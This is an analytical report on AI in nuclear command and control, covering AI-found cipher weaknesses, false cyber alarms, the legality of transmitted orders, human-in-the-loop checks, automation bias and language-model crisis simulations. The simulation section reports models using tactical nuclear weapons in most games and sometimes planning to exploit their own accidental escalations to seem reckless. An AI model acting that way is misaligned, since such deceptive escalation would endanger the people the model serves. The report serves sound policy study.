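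Others are less sure that RSA is safe. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both methods are affected. Prince had received a briefing on the findings but gave no details.

Accounts also differ on whether the NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing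 power. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a request, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Do the findings affect military ciphers?

Nothing public shows that AI has weakened a cipher that protects nuclear orders. Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) report that none of the methods the NSA told operators to remove is approved for US national security systems, and that the agency's guidance doesn't describe them as broken. The NSA has long used unpublished ciphers for some of its most sensitive systems. Keeping a cipher secret gives an adversary's AI less to study, but it prevents outside researchers from finding a flaw first.

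Elliptic curves and RSA are public-key methods, which let people who share no secret agree on a key or check a signature. A launch order may not need these methods, because the armed forces can deliver secret keys to crews in advance.

The closest public result on secret-key ciphers is from July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this type. The shortened version scrambles data in seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Full AES-128 uses ten, and the attack affects no system in use.

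Software updates may be a more likely route into NC3 than the order itself. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the software built into them. If an adversary could forge that signature, a radio or message terminal might install altered software, even if the code on the order remained unbreakable. The NSA warns that signature methods can be difficult to change during a device's lifetime and that some equipment may need new hardware. This is a particular problem for NC3 because its equipment stays in service for decades. The public record does not show which NC3 devices use which signatures.

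The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. SMBlog says the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. An old nuclear order could reveal targets or message formats, but to forge a new order, an adversary would have to decrypt the codes before the armed forces replaced them.

### AI for defence

Defenders can use AI to search their own software for flaws. They have an advantage over intruders because they have the source code and documentation and can test the equipment openly. But they must then repair the flaws, and a major change to message software needs new certification. Suppose an AI tool finds 40 serious flaws and engineers can repair and certify five a month. Clearing the list would take eight months, during which the list would be worth stealing. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials have a similar fear that China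 could steal the AI companies' cryptography research.

Software that monitors the links for jamming could also look for signs of a forger, such as a signal that is stronger than usual or arrives at the wrong time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI could help verify identities and signals. Some of these checks need no machine learning. For example, a count of rejected codes would reveal that someone was guessing codes.

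Machine learning is more useful inside a computer network, where nobody can list every sign of an intrusion. An anomaly detector learns the normal pattern of logins, file changes and traffic, and flags anything unusual. But a detector trained in peacetime may also flag legitimate activity in a crisis, when aircraft take off at short notice, backup command posts open and message traffic rises.

### Why a false alarm could be dangerous

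Suppose each of 250 NC3 components has a detector that gives one false alarm every ten years. Together, the detectors would produce 25 a year, or about two in a month-long crisis. If unusual activity made false alarms five times as common, there would be about ten in that month.

A false alarm about a cyberattack on NC3 could lead leaders to think that an enemy is trying to stop the President from responding, as it might just before a nuclear attack. They might then feel pressure to use their weapons while they could still send orders. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and control among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider nuclear use. A false cyber alarm could also seem to confirm a false missile warning.

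Leaders could misjudge an intruder's purpose even when an alarm is correct, because a spy who wants to read messages may at first look the same as a saboteur who wants to block them. The intruder may also not be working for a government, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Automatic responses add another risk, because software that disconnects any terminal that behaves strangely could stop an order from arriving after a false alarm. An adversary who learned what triggers the software could trigger it deliberately and block orders without breaking any code. Designers could let the software disconnect office computers but require a person's approval before it disconnects a terminal that receives orders.

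They could also have the software report only what it has observed, such as "terminal 6 has rejected 40 messages". Technicians could then look for the cause by sending a test message or inspecting the equipment before anyone told the emergency conference about a possible attack. But these checks can take hours, as they did at F.E. Warren. If the alarm came during a missile warning, officers would have to choose between withholding it and giving the President an unchecked report.

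## Why does a lawful strike depend on accurate transmission?

An altered order is a legal problem as well as a military one. Before a nuclear order goes out, US officials judge whether that particular strike, with its targets, weapons and timing, would be lawful. The crews can check that the order is genuine, but they know too little to judge whether it is lawful. If the message changes on the way or arrives late, or if a cancellation fails to get through, the crews may carry out a strike that nobody has judged lawful.

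### The law on attacks

The law of armed conflict (or law of war) limits how states may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack military objectives but never civilians as such. A military objective is something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A railway bridge could therefore be a lawful target while an army needs it but not after the army has gone.

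Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

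The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and maintains that it does not apply to nuclear weapons. STRATCOM's lawyers nevertheless accept the protocol's core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises ten legal documents that the command released under the Freedom of Information Act. In a 1995 memo, the command's lawyers called the belief that this law doesn't apply to nuclear operations "flatly wrong". Their 2018 briefing covers changing the timing or weapon to protect civilians, and cancelling an attack if necessary. Presidential guidance also requires all nuclear plans to be consistent with the law of armed conflict, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024).

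### Where states disagree

States disagree on whether nuclear use can ever be lawful. The International Court of Justice considered the question in a 1996 advisory opinion, which is not binding. The judges held unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict. The court's president then broke a seven-to-seven tie in favour of the conclusion that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to that law, but that the court could not say whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

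The US position is that there is "no general prohibition in treaty or customary international law" on using nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense's (2016) *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015 and quoted in *Published National Doctrines of Nuclear Weapon States*. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from using them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In *Where Would We Be with Nuclear Weapons Without International Law?*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2025) write that prohibitionist states argue "persuasively" that any use is inherently unlawful. The two lawyers still want states to write the law into their NC3 arrangements, so that any use would be lawful and truly exceptional.

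Nuclear-armed states may also differ in how much they listen to lawyers. Arms Control Wonk's *DOD Law of War Manual and Nukes* (2015) describes a meeting at which an American explained the legal constraints on a President. A French colleague laughed and said, "We would throw the lawyers out the room!" One remark is weak evidence about French practice. Most nuclear-armed states publish little about legal review, so the connection between review and transmission is easiest to show for the United States.

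### What the lawyers approve

According to the Department of Defense handbook, planners build a strike option by choosing a weapon, an aim point and a height for the explosion, based on engineers' estimates of how much blast the target could withstand. They can reduce civilian harm by using a smaller or more accurate weapon, moving the aim point away from the target's centre, or exploding the weapon high enough to avoid significant fallout.

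Each of these choices affects the legal judgement. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a weapon's explosive yield *Y*, so the damaged area *A* grows as

A ∝ Y^(2/3)

A weapon with eight times the yield damages about four times the area. If 10,000 civilians lived in the smaller area, about 40,000 would live in the larger one at the same population density. A lawyer who judged harm to 10,000 civilians proportionate to destroying a submarine base has not approved harm to 40,000.

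Command lawyers must review all operational plans and preplanned targets, and a STRATCOM memo from the late 1990s notes that nuclear weapons are not exempt. Some approvals depend on facts that can change. A factory that contributes to a war only by paying taxes is normally civilian, and STRATCOM's lawyers described attacks on such targets as controversial. To justify attacking one, planners would need intelligence on matters such as its links to military operations, and the justification might no longer hold if those links ended. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* quotes a newer rule that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

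In a crisis, advisers would brief the President on the legal implications of nuclear use. This second legal judgement matters because lawyers made the first one, perhaps years earlier, when they approved the option for circumstances they had imagined. The second might be brief if there were very little time to decide. General Robert Kehler, who led STRATCOM until 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that if warning showed an attack under way, commanders would be in a "playbook" that lawyers had already vetted.

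The order contains only a plan number, a launch time and some codes, not the legal reasoning behind the strike. Kehler (2017) wrote in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* that the crews must have "complete confidence" that others have enforced the highest legal standards, from the choice of targets to the President's command.

US military law also requires crews, like all service members, to obey lawful orders, and it lets them presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. STRATCOM's 2018 briefing adds that subordinates ordinarily have no duty to second-guess their superiors on proportionality. But they must refuse clearly illegal orders, as Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, wrote in a memo on the law of war. A crew would recognize an order to shoot prisoners as illegal, but it can't tell from a plan number whether a strike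 is illegal.

### Five faults in an order

The table gives an invented example of each fault.

| Fault | Example | Could the crew notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | The President chooses option 4, and the crews receive option 14 | Not if the codes match |
| Late arrival | An order for 06:00 arrives at 09:00 | Yes, if the message includes a time |
| Repeated message | A relay aircraft resends an order that the crews have already carried out | Yes, if the message includes a counter |
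| Lost termination order | The President cancels a strike, but the bomber crews don't hear | No |
| Order never given | A headquarters sends a practice order with real codes | Only from clues outside the message |

If the crews receive an option the President did not choose, nobody with authority has judged it necessary or proportionate in this war, even if lawyers have reviewed it and it would be lawful in another. The crews would probably not be guilty of a war crime, which usually requires intent and knowledge, because they believed the order was genuine. The United States would probably still be responsible, since a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces.

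A late order can be unlawful even if every character is correct. Suppose the President orders an attack on missile launchers in a forest, and the order arrives three hours late. The launchers have left and refugees have moved in, so the strike would kill civilians for no military advantage. The two sides might also have agreed to a ceasefire by then. Designers could put an expiry time in the message, but crews would then reject some valid orders that a damaged network had delayed.

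A repeated order could send a second weapon to a target that the first has destroyed. The second explosion would add civilian deaths and little or no military advantage, so it would be hard to defend as proportionate. Planners sometimes assign several weapons to one target to make its destruction more likely, but lawyers can assess the combined harm of a planned strike beforehand. Because copies of the same order arrive over different channels, the crews' equipment has to treat them as a single order.

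The duty to cancel an attack has little effect if the order to cancel doesn't reach the forces carrying it out. If the President learned that a missile warning had been false, the reason for the strike would disappear, and everyone able to stop it would have to try. Bomber crews who never heard the termination order would carry on in good faith. Any legal failing might lie with the officials who, years earlier, accepted a communications link too weak to reach the crews. Nobody can recall a missile, so the legal judgement has to be complete before launch.

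If nobody ordered the strike, the launch message does not reflect any judgement by the president. The strike could still amount to an armed attack by the United States, with no claim of self-defence, even though no American leader wanted it. The country under attack would have a right to defend itself and might be unable to tell that the launch was a mistake.

### The duty to refuse

At the November 2017 hearing, Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he could disobey a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that failed the test of proportionality. Kehler said yes, because the military must refuse illegal orders, though he conceded it would be a very difficult conversation. Senator Ron Johnson asked about an order that had skipped the proper process. Kehler replied that he would have said, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would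 happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

Four days later, General Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, gave a more confident answer at the Halifax International Security Forum (2017). He said he would tell the President that the order was illegal, the President would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he added. A commentary published with the transcript points out that his answer left the same uncertainties as Kehler's testimony, including how formally STRATCOM had discussed such a case.

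Both generals described a senior commander objecting while talking to the President, not a launch crew refusing an order. If Blair is right that the war room sends orders directly to the crews, a commander who was "not ready to proceed" might be unable to stop or delay an order. The commander would also be objecting before the order was sent, too early to catch a fault in transmission.

Some lawyers think individuals could still be liable for obeying. Colangelo (2018) argues that international law holds individuals accountable for following illegal strike orders, even though the legality of nuclear weapons in general remains unresolved. *Manifestly Unlawful* (2023) applies the International Court of Justice's framework to the war in Ukraine and concludes that Russian commanders must disobey any order to use nuclear weapons there. A commander who knows the target and the circumstances could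 act on that conclusion, but a crew given only a plan number might not know which country it was about to attack.

Crews are also poorly placed to judge whether a strike is lawful under domestic law. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the senators that a preventive war against North Korea would need authorisation from Congress. Crews could not tell from a launch order whether Congress had voted.

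### The disputed order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a former airman, says that a crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa stopped a mistaken launch in 1962, but much of the evidence is against him. He worked on Mace missiles, nuclear-armed cruise missiles that the US Air Force kept on the island. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives the fullest version of his story. In his account, a major at the island's missile operations centre broadcast a routine report early on 28 October, during the Cuban missile crisis. The report ended with a launch order, and all three parts of the code matched.

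The captain of Bordne's crew was suspicious because the forces had not moved to DEFCON 1, the highest of five alert levels, and because three of the crew's four targets were outside Russia. He asked for the report again and received the same order. When a lieutenant at another launch centre prepared to fire, the captain ordered armed airmen to be sent to stop him. Finally he told the major either to raise the alert level or to cancel the launch, and the major broadcast an order to stand down.

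The evidence for Bordne's account is his first-hand testimony and partial corroboration from others. The Japanese journalist Ota (2015) reported in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* that a second veteran had anonymously confirmed the account. Blair found it plausible because he knew of two other strike orders sent in error. One went to the crew of a carrier aircraft in 1967. The other, which he dates to the early 1970s, was probably the retransmitted practice order in his later account of the launch process. Blair wrote that both orders failed a check of their codes or format.

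Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites disputed Bordne's account in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, and Air Force historians found no record of the events he described. The newspaper also traced Ota's anonymous witness, who said he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a former Mace technician who co-wrote a history of the missiles, found no record to support Bordne's claim that forces in the Pacific had reached DEFCON 2. A former launch officer told him that crews had no target lists, pouches or launch keys, all of which appear in Bordne's account. But that officer arrived on Okinawa in 1965, so the procedures might have changed by then. Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift.

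Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that missing records would not disprove the account, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. But Bordne also says that the Air Force court-martialled the major, and a trial should have left other witnesses. Without the second veteran's support, the account rests on Bordne's memory alone, which is not enough to establish that a launch nearly happened. Blair's two cases are better evidence that a headquarters can send a false order, although they depend on his word.

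If Bordne is right, the code check missed the mistake and the crew noticed it from other clues, including the major's bored tone. A Minuteman crew today would have fewer such clues, because its order lists no targets. Such clues can also mislead, since a genuine order might have looked just as strange to the crew on Okinawa. Their Mace missiles could reach only a small part of the Soviet Union, and US war plans at the time included targets in China.

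### When the order itself is unlawful

Accurate transmission is necessary for a lawful strike but not sufficient, because a perfect link would deliver an unlawful order just as accurately. If a President ordered a strike on a city to kill its inhabitants, accurate transmission would make the crime more certain.

Unreliable links would be a poor safeguard against a President who orders an unlawful strike, because noise blocks lawful and unlawful orders alike. A link that randomly loses 10% of messages would lose about 10% of unlawful launch orders, but also about the same share of lawful launch orders and termination orders. People who consider every nuclear strike unlawful have no legal reason to want launch orders transmitted accurately, but they still need termination orders to arrive and false orders to fail. States that disagree about nuclear weapons could therefore agree on much of what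 a network should do.

Lawyers, advisers and commanders who are willing to object have to stop an unlawful order before it is transmitted. STRATCOM's lawyers argued in 1995 that their work also makes crews more likely to obey, since people who doubt an order's legality might refuse it. But crews who trust the legal review would also be more likely to carry out an unlawful order if the review were careless or a President ignored it.

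### Software that rewrites an order

Software that paraphrases, summarises, translates or completes an order produces a new text, but the legal judgement applied to the original. Suppose a planner writes, "Strike the airfield at 06:00 unless the ceasefire holds." A language model might shorten this to "Strike the airfield at 06:00." The summary reads well but omits the condition that made the strike lawful. A summary can also mislead a President who is still deciding. If the lawyers approved an option only with an explosion high enough to avoid fallout, and the summary omits this condition, the President may believe that they approved a ground burst too.

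Translation includes converting messages between the formats of old and new equipment. A fixed table can do this, and engineers can test every entry, even if there are 1,000 plan numbers. A learned translator might convert all 1,000 correctly in tests and then get one wrong when it appears in a different message.

Completion is dangerous because a model fills gaps with whatever was common in its training data. Suppose noise damages a plan number. The received signal favours plan 4 over plan 9 by three to one, but plan 9 appeared 20 times as often in the exercises from which the model learned. If the model combines the two correctly, it gives plan 9 a probability of

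20 / (20 + 3) ≈ 87%

It prints plan 9, although the signal pointed to plan 4 and a President in a real war would not choose each plan as often as exercise planners do. An error-correcting code avoids this problem because the sender calculates the code's extra characters from the order being sent. If the message is too damaged to correct, the receiver can reject it and wait for another copy.

A keyed authentication code would reveal a change made to an order between the war room and the crew, but not one made before officers attach the code or after the crew's terminal verifies it. Designers would have to keep software that rewrites orders out of both stages, which would also fit the policy in Section 1638 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025.

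A learned component could still check an order if it had no power to change or delay it. The best place for this check would be the war room, while the President is still on the line. A model could compare a recording of the President's choice with the draft order and show officers both versions if they differed. If officers made an error in one of every 1,000 orders and the model caught 95% of these errors, one order in 20,000 would still contain an error, provided that the model and the officers did not mishear the same word. If the model also wrongly flagged one correct draft in 50, false flags would outnumber true ones by about 21 to one. Each false flag would add only the few seconds it takes to ask the President again.

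Officers could get much of this benefit without machine learning by reading the option back and waiting for the President to confirm it. A machine-learning checker at the crew's end would have nothing to compare the order with. It could only flag the message as unusual, and a genuine order to start a nuclear war would also look highly unusual.

### Who answers for an error

Hays quotes General Cotton telling Congress in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", but Cotton did not specify which humans. The *Law of War Manual* places legal obligations on people, not weapons, so nobody could meet a legal duty by saying the software was responsible.

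Suppose a speech-recognition model transcribes "four" as "fourteen", an officer approves the draft, and the crews launch. The crews acted on an order they reasonably believed was genuine. The officer might face a charge of dereliction of duty for skipping a required comparison. But the officer would be hard to blame if the screen showed only the model's text and allowed ten seconds to approve it. The officials who accepted the model might be at fault if they knew how often it made mistakes and required no second check. US courts often protect contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. No court has ruled on a case like this.

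The state might therefore be responsible without any individual being liable. The Lieber Institute notes that domestic law does not excuse a breach of international law, so the United States could not escape responsibility by showing that its own rules had allowed the software.

The Pentagon could reduce this gap by naming an official who must approve each component that handles an order, along with its known error rate. It could also keep the original recording and every later version of the text, so that investigators could find where a change occurred. There might be no investigation after a nuclear war, so the approval requirement would help mainly beforehand, by giving the official a personal reason to reject software that rewrites orders.

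## Does a human in the loop prevent a wrong order?

When a human is in the loop, a person must act before a system's output takes effect. This prevents a wrong order only if the person can tell that something is wrong and has time to respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, so a human is in the loop, but the leader can judge the recommendation only by using information from the same chain.

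Lin also points out that nobody has settled what "the loop" includes. It certainly includes the decision to launch, but maybe not the assessment of warning data or the choice of targets to recommend. The US promise covers actions critical to "informing" the President's decisions as well as executing them, so it seems to include both the assessment and the choice of targets. Even so, an officer who clicked "confirm" on every warning would satisfy it. Lin finds phrases such as "meaningful human control" more reassuring because, even without a firm definition, they make people ask what the human is supposed to do.

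An order can be wrong because it changed between the President and the crews, or because the President gave it for a false reason. The checks in force direction can catch some changes to an order, but not a false reason.

### How a false picture leads to a genuine order

The President acts on information from situation monitoring, planning and decision-making. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe how these functions pass information to one another. Sensors detect a possible launch, decision-support software combines the detection with other intelligence, and targeting software uses the results to update the target list. By their account, US systems already automate some of the work of assessing threats, tracking force readiness and presenting options. Software also composes the emergency action message once a person has decided.

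Errors can grow as they pass from one program to the next. Suppose a satellite detects a hot exhaust, and a classifier gives a 70% probability that it comes from a missile rather than a space rocket. A language model summarises this as "missile launch detected" and leaves out the probability. Planning software then moves the options for an immediate launch to the top of the list, and the President, with a few minutes to choose, picks the first. The war room encodes the choice correctly and the crews carry it out. If the exhaust came from a space rocket, the country has started a nuclear war by mistake, even though a person approved the strike and force direction worked as designed.

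Merging data can also hide where a warning came from. An operator who looked only at a merged picture, such as the one the Pathfinder tool produces, could not tell whether one sensor or five had detected an object, so it matters how easily operators can open the original data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop more technology of this kind, which would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

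AI in conventional weapons and intelligence systems can also affect nuclear decisions, as Shanahan fears. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, while the department concentrates on uses that include planning and intelligence analysis. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis is one of the ways Shanahan fears AI could influence nuclear decisions.

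Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would be hard to enforce. If an analyst used a language model to summarise intercepted messages, and the summary passed through three more reports on its way to STRATCOM, the last author might not know that a model had written any of it.

### The training tape of 1979

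In November 1979, a training tape in a warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin uses the incident as a test case for AI in early warning. He argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have interpreted the tape as a real attack. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

Whether he is right depends on where the AI would have got its data. Software that used the warning computer's output would have found a complete and consistent attack, while software connected directly to each radar and satellite would have found nothing unusual, because the tape did not affect the sensors. Officers resolved the alarm in much the same way, by contacting the warning sites, which had detected no missiles.

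According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system issues an alert only if at least two independent kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a ground radar, detect a threat. This safeguard might not have helped, because a realistic training tape would contain both detections. If software applied the rule after the two data streams had come together in one computer, the tape would satisfy it. The rule protects against a faulty sensor, but it protects against a faulty computer only if the streams stay separate until someone compares them.

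Other outside information would have shown that the data came from the training tape, such as the exercise schedule, a list of the programs running on the computer, or a label on every training record. A program with fixed rules could have checked all of these.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a severe crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. A classifier trained only on sensor data would give both alarms the same score. A person would know about the crisis, but that knowledge would also make a false alarm more convincing.

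Lin's argument therefore holds for an AI that has only merged sensor data. But the tape would also have fooled a person who saw only the warning computer's screen, and software with access to the exercise schedule might have caught the error. People protect against this kind of error mainly when they have information that the machine lacks.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may lead people to act on bad advice, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

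Operators have contributed to deaths both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting their correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and its operators habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

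Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

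Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, compared with 23% for the public. Both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an AI described as thoroughly tested.

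Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's. The switching rates alone are not enough to show this, because they combine changes after right advice with changes after wrong advice. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so the public may have changed more answers because they found the task harder.

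The cadets still changed their answers fairly often when the advice contradicted them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, about half of it would have contradicted the first answer. If people also changed their answers only when contradicted, the cadets did so in about 28% of disagreements and the public in about 46%.

Real warning officers might defer more than the cadets did, because a warning system is right nearly all the time. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. But warning officers might also defer less, because they have years of training and more than ten seconds to decide. Identifying aircraft for a survey is also very different from telling a President that missiles are on the way.

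### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises leaders could affect an order even if it has no connection to the weapons. Researchers have therefore tested what such models choose to do in simulated crises, and the results differ widely.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn they chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

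The games also included a rough equivalent of a wrong order. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This twice took GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, when it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents, for example by letting the opponent think they were reckless. An AI adviser that responded this way to a real launch error would make the error much harder to contain.

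GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions instead of games in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's.

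The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not notice this. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

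The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate of any country. By contrast, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. That research used older models and was not limited to nuclear choices, so both results could be correct.

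Part of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. That is still far below Payne's 64%, so the games themselves probably encouraged escalation. They had winners and losers, and one of the leaders had a risk-tolerant style.

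Neither study can predict what would happen in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones. Most importantly, neither study measured whether a leader would follow a model's advice. The results are still a good reason not to make one model a leader's only adviser, since its advice could vary between runs or depend on a deadline.

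### When a person's check helps

Much depends on the human reviewer. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer checks every output before it takes effect.

| Who checks | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| An alert checker | 80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A checker who defers to the tool | 20% | 0% | 0.8% |
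| A checker who distrusts the tool | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |

All three arrangements with a checker have a human in the loop, but the alert checker leaves a quarter as many errors as the one who defers. The distrustful checker catches as many errors as the alert one but also rejects more correct outputs. Because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones, these rejections make the result worse than having no check at all. A checker who catches 80% of the errors helps only if they reject fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs.

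The table gives all errors equal weight, but nuclear planners would not. A false report of an attack could start a war, while a missed attack could destroy a country's missiles before it launches them. A country that could retaliate with submarines might accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms.

### What AI could add

People make mistakes without AI too, and AI might catch some of them. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. AI could also detect unusual sensor readings that point to a faulty instrument, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

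A second opinion is most useful if it is independent. Suppose an officer is wrong about 5% of warnings and a tool about 1%, and their errors are unrelated. If the officer judges first, without seeing the tool's answer, both will be wrong only 0.05% of the time. They will disagree in about 6% of cases, which a third person can then examine. If the officer sees the tool's answer first and always accepts it, the error rate is 1%, and there are no disagreements to reveal mistakes. Bad data that led both to the same error, like the 1979 tape, would remove most of the benefit.

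AI could also help counter the pressure of a crisis. McDonnell and colleagues mention a proposal by the researcher Jaganath Sankaran for an AI that would present the case that no nuclear launch is happening, even when everyone fears one. This would be dangerous if an attack were real and the case persuasive.

AI might also give leaders more time by detecting an attack earlier or assessing it faster. If software brought the briefing forward by three minutes in Blair's timeline, the President would have about ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

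Competition could use up the extra time. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if the United States, Russia and China all use AI to decide and act faster, their leaders may end up with less time. A leader who thought an adversary's AI-enabled weapons could destroy the country's defences within minutes might respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on one nuclear base, before learning whether the attack extended any further. This could happen even if the adversary's weapons were actually much slower.

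### Choices that make checking more likely

Designers and commanders can influence whether a person checks a tool's output or just accepts it.

| Choice | Encourages checking | Encourages deference |
|---|---|---|
| Order of judgement | The officer records a view before seeing the tool's answer | The tool's answer appears first |
| Display | A probability, the sensors behind it and the age of the data | A single verdict |
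| Default | A recommendation lapses if nobody approves it | The next program starts work unless somebody objects |
| Exercises | The tool is sometimes wrong, and sometimes switched off | The tool is always available and always right |
| Objections | Any warning officer can ask for a direct call to a sensor site | Only a senior commander can question the tool |

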